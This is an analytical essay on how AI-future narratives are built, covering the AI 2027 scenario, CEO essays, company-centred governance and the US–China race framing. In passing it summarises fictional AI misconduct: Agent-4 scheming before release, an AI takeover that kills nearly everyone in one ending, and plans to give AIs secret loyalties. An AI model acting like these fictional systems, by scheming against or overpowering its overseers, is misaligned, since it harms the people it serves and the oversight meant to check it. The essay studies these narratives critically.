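The narrator also expresses opinions. When OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, the narrator mocks the company by putting "responsibly" in quotation marks. Chinese officials, however, "rightly" fear American cyberattacks. The most revealing passage is in the August chapter, where China's leaders conclude that small gaps in AI capability today will become critical military gaps tomorrow. The narrator then says that China is on the wrong side of "this dynamic" without repeating the qualifier "in their eyes", and so presents one government's belief as a fact about the fictional world.

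The plot gives more evidence about a scenario's values than any single sentence. In the race ending, America's lead does not save it from the AIs. In the slowdown ending, America keeps its lead, which gives it effective control of a world government. Together, the endings contradict the claim that America must race at full speed but keep the premise that whoever has the most advanced AI under control will dominate everyone else. The September sentence should therefore get two codes. The argument against pausing probably belongs to the company's leaders, but the narrator shares their belief that an AI lead brings control of the future.

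*AI 2027* has a third voice, in which the writers step outside the story and speak as "we", often in boxed notes. They describe the story as one of many possible futures, and think it would be importantly different, and more hopeful, if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in readable English. On whether the future is fixed or open, these notes count as "open", and a researcher who left them out would make the scenario look more fatalistic than it is.

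Separating the characters' views from the writers' can also become an excuse. If every awkward assumption belongs to a character, then no scenario has any values. But the writers chose who takes part in each debate. In September, they have a company's safety team debate its leaders with no outsider present.

A text's purpose also affects how researchers code it. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, so when its President calls for an end to the race, he is voicing the writers' advice. The same speech in *AI 2027* would be only a guess about what a president might say. *Back to the Future?*, a paper on how stories about the future work, argues that neither literary scholars nor professional futurists have a usable set of tools for reading scenarios as narratives. The paper pays particular attention to tense, which matters here because *AI 2027* is written in the present tense, making a guess about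 October 2027 read like a news report.

### How much weight can a coding bear?

Oldenburg and Papyshev use MIRI's manifesto to represent everyone who fears extinction, but it is not typical. MIRI considers disaster nearly certain without drastic action. Eli Lifland gives a 25 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover in a near-full-speed race, which is grim but a different position, and his team includes Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that they offer a snapshot of three dominant narratives, using texts that set out each camp's foundational arguments, and do not claim to cover every view. That is reasonable, but it supports conclusions only about three documents, while their title and conclusion are about the narratives that govern AI.

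They also don't describe having a second person code the texts independently, and some of their labels would have benefited from a second opinion. For example, they write that only DAIR puts refusal, the idea that not building something can be a principled choice, at the centre. Yet they also report that MIRI wants an international response that would halt or strictly regulate AI development, which another coder could easily have labelled as refusal too.

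When two people do code the same passages, researchers can measure how far they agree beyond what luck would produce. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people label 100 passages "fixed" or "open", each uses both labels equally often, and they agree on 80. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. This means the coders achieved 60 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance, a weaker result than the raw 80 percent suggests.

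*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) is a larger review with a more careful design. The researchers searched two academic databases for papers on existential risk from AI and found 233 records, which they narrowed to 81 papers by removing duplicates and screening abstracts. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet. They report that the papers often compare AI with human beings and rarely discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Because this gap recurs across the 81 papers, it is better evidence about the field than a gap in one manifesto would be.

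Several coders can still share a blind spot. In their introduction, Bareis and colleagues say that close ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's study, Andreessen is the leading opponent of that agenda. Andreessen's manifesto supports their reading, since he attacks people who worry about such risks in it. Both teams are critical of existential-risk thinking, yet they place Andreessen, one of the most prominent people in the debate, on opposite sides.

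Researchers also can't learn about readers such as Vance by coding a scenario. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in 2025 whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, and worried that China might not pause too. His answer closely resembles the September passage, but rereading *AI 2027* can't show whether he picked up the idea there or had held it for years and found it confirmed.

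People who use the method mostly accept this. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett describes the chief executives' essays as attempts to establish an imaginary, and says that showing whether they succeeded would take other methods and data. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how the ideas they found reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. The STEPS Centre recommends combining discourse analysis with ethnography, in which researchers spend time watching people at work, and warns that doing this properly is slow and expensive. It thinks the effort is worth making because imaginaries help to justify what scientists and officials do, and it wants them open to debate. That reason does not depend on coding being an exact measurement.

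## Why are AI companies the main characters?

The Americans who make the important decisions in *AI 2027* nearly all work for one company or for the President. Other people usually find out afterwards. When OpenBrain keeps its Agent-2 model in-house in January 2027, only an "elite silo" knows what the model can do. The silo consists of the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only release outside the company as deployment, so the institute doesn't know what Agent-2 can do.

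Fewer people then have access to OpenBrain's work, as its contract with the Pentagon comes to require security clearances. Some foreign employees lose their places. So do people who sympathise with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. In July the other American AI companies realise they are falling behind and call for immediate regulation, but OpenBrain already has the President on its side.

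### How a committee ends up in charge

The government gets involved through a contract instead of a law. In February the President considers nationalising OpenBrain, but his advisers, who lead technology companies, tell him this would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. In October the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after employees protest.

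In the slowdown ending, the President invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He uses it to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Their chief executives get seats in the merged project. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.

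These people then rewrite the Spec, the document that sets out how OpenBrain's models should behave. Under the new version, the committee's formal orders outrank those of any project leader, and changes to the Spec need the full committee's approval. The superintelligence that arrives in April 2028 therefore answers to the committee. Members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI, which stops any of them from secretly using it against the rest, but the arrangement does much less to protect everyone else.

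*AI 2027* acknowledges how alarming this is. A note compares the committee to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a generation that gains the power to shape all later ones as it likes. The committee's members ask whether an AI that balances everyone's interests should count all humans or only Americans, and mostly avoid answering. During the 2028 election, the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AIs. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, which satisfies most voters, and the Vice President wins.

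### Barkett's two essays

AI companies also write about the future, and their versions are much more cheerful. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away. A few weeks later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long and far more cautious in tone. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett finds the same four rhetorical operations in both essays.

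He calls one of them self-exemption, in which a writer distances himself from people who hype AI and then makes claims as large as theirs. Amodei, for example, said he had avoided writing about AI's benefits partly because he disliked leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicted that AI could double the human lifespan, cure most mental illness and bring about an "eternal 1991", meaning a lasting worldwide victory for liberal democracy.

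Barkett distinguishes self-exemption from ordinary caution by asking whether the caveats narrow the claims that follow, and he thinks Amodei's do not. But nobody can compare the essay with a version that lacks the caveats. Amodei also discusses five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of physical processes and a shortage of data, which does look like an attempt to narrow his claims. Altman is a poor example of self-exemption because Barkett's only evidence is a sentence in which Altman admits that there will be serious challenges, and admitting to risks is different from disowning hype.

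Teleological naturalization means presenting a result of human choices as the next step in history. Altman presents the Intelligence Age as the successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up the technical achievement as "deep learning worked". Barkett argues persuasively that this account leaves out the researchers who backed rival methods and the investors who decided where the money went.

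Barkett's conclusion that both essays treat AGI as historically inevitable rests mostly on Altman's essay and is less persuasive for Amodei's. In the main passage Barkett quotes, Amodei writes that humanity was already heading toward the rule of law and democracy, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". He is writing about political values, and he does not call even those inevitable.

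Barkett's third term, qualified acknowledgment, covers passages that concede a problem and immediately explain why it will not matter much. On jobs, Altman writes that he has no fear of people running out of things to do, and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei describes his five limits but still guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Barkett objects that such figures are guesses that look like calculations. Amodei does say he is guessing, but readers are likely to remember his figure longer than they remember that he said so.

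The last operation is implicit indispensability. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, and Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice. According to Barkett, the word "we" shifts between meaning humanity and meaning the company, and the benefits the essays describe, including growth for poor countries, seem to depend on the companies continuing their work. This is the hardest of the four operations to test, because Barkett treats a company's absence from the text as a sign of its importance, and a critic could also fairly have called frequent mentions self-promotion. The better evidence is that no other institution appears as a possible leader. Barkett says the state appears in Amodei's essay mainly as a military and geopolitical instrument.

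### Does the job write the essay?

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar futures, even though the companies compete for the same customers and disagree about risk. Barkett concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from the companies' shared position. Both work at the frontier of a technology that could transform society, with few established rules, large commercial interests and a public that doubts their motives. A company in that position has to explain why a private business should be developing such a technology at all, and a story in which the future depends on the company provides that explanation.

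Barkett considers whether the essays could be signals to investors and regulators, and whether companies in a young industry tell the same story because it brings in money for all of them. He accepts that imitation and market pressure may have contributed but doubts that they explain so close a resemblance. He does not discuss Amodei's time at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The two men had shared an employer as well as a position, and their time at the same company may explain some of the resemblance.

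Two essays cannot separate these causes. Separating them would require studying a company in a different position, and Barkett says none is directly comparable. This is because he limits his claim to frontier companies that stress safety, address policymakers and speak of civilisation being at stake. Only OpenAI and Anthropic meet these conditions, and he used both to form the theory. He suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next. DeepMind would be a good test, since its parent company makes large profits from other businesses and has less need to justify its existence through AGI. Barkett also has no evidence about readers.

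Newer writing by the same two men allows a rough check of Barkett's pattern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". Axios, which saw the 38-page essay before publication, reported on it in January (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Some of the pattern remains. Amodei distances himself from people who discuss AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way, and he writes that those who do not build AI every day badly misjudge how often neat arguments fail. The second remark is a more direct claim to authority for company insiders than anything Barkett quotes from 2024.

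The rest of the pattern fits the essay badly. Risk is now its subject instead of a concession. Amodei names Anthropic when he describes how quickly AI is improving. He asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state, and the dangers he lists include a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" using AI to seize power. He thinks governments will have to impose some binding rules, but he wants them kept light until there is stronger evidence of danger.

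Altman's writing has changed too. In his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* describes "a kind of inevitability" in the essay, which supports Barkett. But Altman also called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" (quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*) and wrote that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any person, company or country.

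By 2026 AGI itself had become less prominent. According to TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, a new statement of Altman's principles mentions AGI only in passing and puts more weight on getting AI widely used. Altman and Pachocki (2026) open *Built for broad benefit* with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, and explicitly present the text as OpenAI's plan.

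OpenAI was still a frontier company in 2026, so if its position had compelled its leaders to write in one way, the style should have lasted longer. The comparison is imperfect because a company plan and a personal essay belong to different genres, a problem Barkett chose his texts to avoid. Even so, the newer texts suggest that the four operations describe the mood of late 2024 better than they describe a fixed feature of such companies. The heads of the companies do still tell the public what is coming and which rules would be reasonable.

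### Where the scenario writers come from

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, and *AI 2027* lists experience there among the things that informed its best guess. This probably helps explain why the scenes inside OpenBrain are so vivid. Researchers go to bed and wake up to another week's worth of progress, and teams argue over whether a safety result means anything. Someone who had spent those years working for a Senate committee would have known less about training runs and more about legislation.

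Working at an AI company can both bias and inform a writer. If these companies make their most important decisions in small private meetings, a former employee is more likely than an outsider to know it. That experience did not lead to a flattering portrait of OpenBrain. The company misleads the public and the British government, and in one ending its AI kills nearly everyone.

The team's later work is a better test of how much the writers' backgrounds matter. Much of the same group wrote *AI 2040*, in which governments set the pace. Their careers had not changed, but they were writing for a different purpose. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that the new scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". This suggests that the writers put a company at the centre of *AI 2027* because they expected governments to leave it there. The test is imperfect,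 since Thomas Larsen led the second project and some of the writers were new. Even in their preferred future, companies build the AI. Axios quotes the plan's description of "multiple companies across multiple countries" moving slowly towards superintelligence.

### The case for writing about companies

The best defence of making AI companies the main characters is that it is accurate. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and few organisations can afford them. In *AI 2027*'s estimates for August 2027, American companies hold 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, including 20 percent at OpenBrain, while China holds 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but the story would work with somewhat different ones. Whoever runs the chips sees the results first, so a writer who gave the leading role to a member of Congress would have to explain how she learned what the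 models could do.

AI companies see their models before the public does. Amodei writes that he can feel the pace of progress at Anthropic, partly because he sees how the next few months of models are shaping up. A model can also be dangerous while it is still inside the company that built it. In AI 2027, Agent-4 schemes before any member of the public has used it.

Tom Reed, summarising a podcast interview, reports an estimate that fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially if they agreed to. A scenario with few characters may therefore be realistic about who has power.

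Unlike the essays that Barkett studied, *AI 2027* also treats this concentration as a danger. In the slowdown ending, some members of the project fantasise about taking over the world by giving the AIs secret loyalties. The President tells himself that he must act first, because nobody voted for the chief executive of a "democratically unaccountable tech company". To support this concern, *AI 2027* cites a real email from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Sutskever warned against creating a structure that would let one person become a dictator.

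Barkett's main worry about the chief executives' essays is that they leave out other ways of governing AI. He would like public forums that identify the points where development could change direction and treat them as choices. A story that divides on a 6–4 vote partly does this, because readers can see that slowing down was possible and how close it came to being rejected.

The concentration of computing power explains why a company's executives sit on the committee, but not why members of Congress are absent. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent because a president invokes a statute that Congress passed, so the law determines where the chips go in this story. Barkett makes a related point about the past, citing the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that public money paid for much of the research behind the internet, GPS and deep learning.

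Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees, including senior executives, had asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that an executive order had set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models. It also said that officials had reportedly discussed buying stakes in the major AI companies, and that Altman had suggested OpenAI could hand over shares. The government was clearly involved, but mostly through the President's officials dealing directly with companies, much as in the scenario. Congress's contribution was a bill that, according to Transformer's headline, might not get far.

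### A legislature, a court or a public laboratory

A scenario with Congress at its centre could begin in October 2027 of *AI 2027*, when many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. In the published story, this leads to little beyond some payments to people who have lost their jobs. Congress could instead refuse to fund the Pentagon's contract with OpenBrain until outside inspectors had examined Agent-4. The plot would then depend on whether a bill could pass in the few weeks before Agent-4 finished designing its successor. The bill might well fail, and readers would learn more from a story about how it failed than from the Vice President's remark that Congress is slow.

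*AI 2027* does imagine a larger role for Congress in an appendix on who rules the future. In this outcome, some committee members go to the press or to Congress with evidence that colleagues are plotting to subvert democracy. Congress demands control of the AIs, and it might succeed if the committee is divided, because then no single faction can turn the AIs on everyone else. Control could later spread from Congress to the public. *AI 2027* considers this outcome plausible, but also finds it plausible that the committee keeps its power indefinitely.

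In *AI 2027*, the President shuts down five companies. *AI 2027* notes that this is possible only because their leaders cooperate, filing no lawsuits and accepting token payments for their computing power. If one of them had sued, a court could have ruled in time to matter. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later. The slowdown in *AI 2027* delays superintelligence by four months. The court might not have ruled against the President, since he has a statute behind him and Truman did not. In the nuclear cases that Jasanoff and Kim studied, the Supreme Court also left technical dangers to Congress and its regulator. But even if the President had won, he would have had to defend his reasons in public.

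Researchers have already written about public AGI laboratories. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a scenario in which the American government takes direct control of AGI development, and proposes four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks. It starts from the premise that private companies now do the work with minimal oversight. Moving the work into government would further increase the President's power over AI, so a story about such a laboratory would need to specify who sets its budget, who can read its results and who can dismiss its director. The diplomats in *AI 2027* briefly discuss an international version, a "CERN for AI" named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together, but they choose to do nothing.

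Altman and Pachocki's example of rural electricity suggests a less dramatic plot. In the mid-1930s about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private utilities expected to lose money on lines to scattered customers. In 1935 President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to cooperatives so that farmers could build and own the lines. An AGI scenario based on that history would still have companies making the equipment and selling some of the power, but its important scenes would take place in a federal loan office and at meetings where farmers voted on where the lines should go.

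## Where does the US–China race framing come from?

In the scenario *AI 2027*, people who want to keep building more powerful AI point to China, and they usually get their way. American companies and officials had been making this argument since about 2017, years before the scenario was published, by describing AI as a race with China. At first most of them meant a contest for markets, military contracts and prestige, which has no natural end. By 2025, some meant a race to build superintelligence, which could let the first country to succeed dominate all the others for good.

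People use "AI race" for two different contests, which are easy to confuse. In 2020, the House Armed Services Committee recommended that the United States focus on winning "the AI race". *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong post, cites this example and argues that it was at best unclear whether people who talked this way meant world domination or "just another economic competition".

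### How the prize grew

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence firms soon began to cite it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the spring of 2026, describes how they used it. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that his warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones.

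The second meaning took hold in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, people around President Biden came to believe that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. The administration had already restricted China's access to advanced chips that October, and came to see chips as the way to keep China from reaching AGI first.

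Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, turned these beliefs into a strategy. On 4 June 2024, as Lawfare reported, he released the book-length *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, draws on the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition lost 292 people while destroying an Iraqi army of roughly equal size. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and even a few months might be enough.

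In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that China could still win. It can build power plants much faster than America can, and he thinks security at American AI companies is so poor that spies could steal their algorithms or even a finished model. He also argues that a close race would leave no time for safety, because America could slow down at the most dangerous moments if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because a country that cheated for a few months might gain a permanent advantage. He would rather America get far ahead and offer China a deal once China knows it has lost.

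That last step is the weakest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that for it to hold, China would have to watch its rival approach total dominance without going to war to prevent it. Aschenbrenner himself warns that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". He also has money at stake. Transformer reports that shortly after publishing, he started a hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He may still sincerely believe his argument, so the fund is a reason to check it but not to dismiss it.

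The race framing appeared in an official document in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In July 2025, the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, whose first line describes a race for "global dominance" in AI.

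The action plan returned to something closer to the older meaning of the race, so these three texts don't show a single idea gaining political influence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, winning meant the world running on American technology. The two meanings led to opposite policies on chips. Biden's officials wanted to keep them from China, while Sacks preferred to have Chinese AI run on American chips rather than give China a reason to make its own.

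Opponents of AI regulation have also invoked the race. A campaign against a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the action plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. People have used the race to justify both restricting chip exports and expanding them, so it probably isn't what decides the policy.

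### How *AI 2027* builds the race in

Aschenbrenner had written about the moment when the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and had described stolen models and a two-month lead. *AI 2027* includes all three, and its chapter on the middle of 2026 is called "China Wakes Up". The overlap doesn't prove borrowing, since Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, and Aschenbrenner both came from OpenAI and could have picked up the same worries there. They also draw different conclusions, as Aschenbrenner recommends that America race to win, whereas the scenario's race ending kills nearly everyone.

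*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a dominance doctrine from an extinction doctrine. Believers in the first expect whichever country builds superintelligence first to control it and so overpower the rest. Believers in the second expect nobody to control it. *AI 2027* has an ending for each doctrine, with extinction in the race ending and dominance in the slowdown ending.

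The plot rules out the alternatives to a race one at a time. Hawks in the Chinese party persuade a reluctant leader that he can no longer ignore the race, and the theft of Agent-2 then strengthens the sense of an arms race. By August 2027 American diplomats are discussing how a treaty might work, noting that large data centres are easy to spot and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But officials would rather increase America's lead, and China's diplomatic overtures fail.

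In the October chapter of AI 2027, opponents of a slowdown tell the Oversight Committee that it would sacrifice America's lead unless the government bombed the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which they treat as extreme and unlikely. Yet in the same chapter China publicly joins European leaders, India, Israel and Russia in demanding a pause. In this scenario, then, Washington is at least as much an obstacle to an agreement as Beijing. Frightened officials may well behave this way, though AI 2040: Plan A, from the same group, depicts the two governments making a deal.

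The two-month gap is also less frightening than the characters think. In August DeepCent is moving at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, so it would need roughly four months to make the progress OpenBrain made in two. It has also just lost its last spy. If those rates held, OpenBrain could stop for several weeks to examine Agent-4 and still be ahead. This estimate is rough because DeepCent would speed up as its models improved. The safety team also wants to design a replacement for Agent-4, which would take longer. But whether a pause could hand China the future depends on its length, which the leaders who make this argument never specify.

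### "The most dangerous fiction"

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, concludes that the story of China racing toward lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He disputes the claim that China is already racing to superintelligence, but in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

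In a 2025 article for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, report that most of the influential advisers to the Chinese government doubt that AGI is imminent. They find no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The government has concentrated on getting businesses to use AI, partly to move the economy away from cheap exports. It also encourages companies to publish their models openly, which would make a decisive lead harder to protect. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies.

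Specialists on China give a similar account. The publication Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for using AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, which no country can win but which a country can fall behind in using.

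These sources are less independent than they look. The Transformer article's writer and Transformer's editor have each co-written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him in a 2025 paper against racing, and they co-wrote, with one other person, the 2026 paper that quotes him. Sheehan's agreement is therefore stronger evidence than another citation would be. All of them work mostly from public evidence, and a government that wanted to surprise its rival would not announce that it was racing.

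### How China competes

Chinese leaders do describe AI as a contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which gives a more even-handed account of the race than Ó hÉigeartaigh does, reports that at a study session on 31 October 2018, Xi Jinping told the country to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. It argues that party leaders treat AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival and remove restraints that might slow its spread. In April 2025 Xi called on China to "secure a competitive edge in AI", though *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US and China* (Wong, 2025) notes that he did not name the United States.

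In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan, about $137 billion, in financial support for the AI industry over five years. Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than their government admits to. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. By October 2025 NBC News was reporting that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed.

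Chinese funding figures and terminology both need careful interpretation. A bank's pledge to a whole industry can pay for factory robots and chip packaging as easily as for a frontier model. Zhipu AI raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous. When officials promised in the March 2026 Five-Year Plan to "explore development paths" for AGI, they may have had in mind something closer to a versatile tool than to the weapon Aschenbrenner describes.

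Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrow claim therefore holds up. China competes hard in AI, but there is little public evidence that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate the world. The broader claim that Americans invented the idea of an AI contest would be wrong, as an older study helps to show.

*Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, uses the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries to compare the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. It finds that all four governments told much the same story, in which AI was inevitable and would disrupt everything, other countries were competing for it, the nation had a proud history to live up to, and its leaders had to act.

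The governments had very different aims for AI. China's 2017 plan gave the state the leading role and valued AI partly as a means of keeping society stable. The US government trusted private companies and promised to remove obstacles for them. Germany hoped that "AI made in Germany" would become a mark of quality for its industry, and France presented its strategy as "AI for humanity". The study covers documents from before ChatGPT, so it can't show what governments later thought about superintelligence, but it does show that a government can invoke international competition without imagining a single winner. Bareis and Katzenbach add that when governments fund these visions heavily, they help bring them about and make other paths harder to take.

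### When believing in a race starts one

Game theory can show how a belief about a rival becomes self-fulfilling. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back, which gives four possible outcomes. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for the United States, and China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The first two columns of numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), and the third is a variation on them.

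| Outcome | Case for racing | Doubts about winning | Racing alone is dangerous too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The US races, China holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The US holds back, China races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Best choice for the US** | Race, whatever China does | Race if there is any chance that China will | Race only if China is more likely than not to |

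The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gets America 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races, so America does better by racing whatever it believes China will do. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a war to stop the leader. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt the winner would dominate. AI may improve in many small steps, so a country slightly ahead would gain only a slight advantage. Rivals can also steal models or sabotage data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce a large lead, but it would also raise the risk that no human controls the result, in which case no country would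 win.

Others doubt, for different reasons, that winning the race would bring a lasting advantage. In Lawfare, critics of the race metaphor say that military AI has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. A commentator for the Lowy Institute argues that Chinese labs are close enough behind to follow soon after any American breakthrough, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

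Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in the strict sense, because in the second column racing never leaves America worse off, and it still leaves America better off if China races. A government that even slightly suspected its rival of racing would therefore race too.

Their case is stronger if racing alone is also dangerous, as it is in the third column. Their list of risks supports this, since a misaligned AI could seize power from whichever country built it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion while accepting that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. They argue that this advantage is what would make a race so likely to end in war, loss of control or the erosion of democracy at home.

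In the third column, beliefs decide the outcome. If American leaders think there is a 30 percent chance that China will race, holding back is worth 0.7 × 3, or 2.1, while racing is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1, or 1.7, so they should hold back. If they put the chance at 70 percent, holding back is worth 0.9 and racing 1.3, so they should race. Suppose the 70 percent estimate is wrong and China did not intend to race. Once China sees America racing, its best reply is to race too, because 1 is better than 0. The mistaken belief has then come true, and each country gets 1 instead of 3. Different payoffs could move the 50 percent tipping point, but the mechanism would be the same.

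There is some small-scale evidence of this. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the American action plan came out. One Chinese participant said its opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

A belief in a race does not always produce one. In the third column, the belief has no effect if each government can see, through inspections for example, that the other is holding back. Race talk also matters less if leaders think a mutual race would be worse than losing. If the 1 in the third column became −1, holding back would be the best choice whatever China did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory, though they leave this possibility out of their tables. Not everyone would rank the outcomes that way. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall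 the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

The tables don't show what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to answer that question because, they argue, nobody can ever be certain of this, though the characters in *AI 2027* think they are.

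### China in 2026, in the story and outside it

In *AI 2027*, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Companies have to share their findings, and the best researchers gradually join a collective led by DeepCent. A secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant receives more than 80 percent of China's new AI chips, and the collective controls nearly half of the country's existing computing power. Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips.

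As far as anyone outside China can tell, none of this happened. Transformer reported in the spring that the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which any serious state effort to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI sought money on the stock market and was not absorbed into a national collective. In the autumn, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to beat America to superintelligence.

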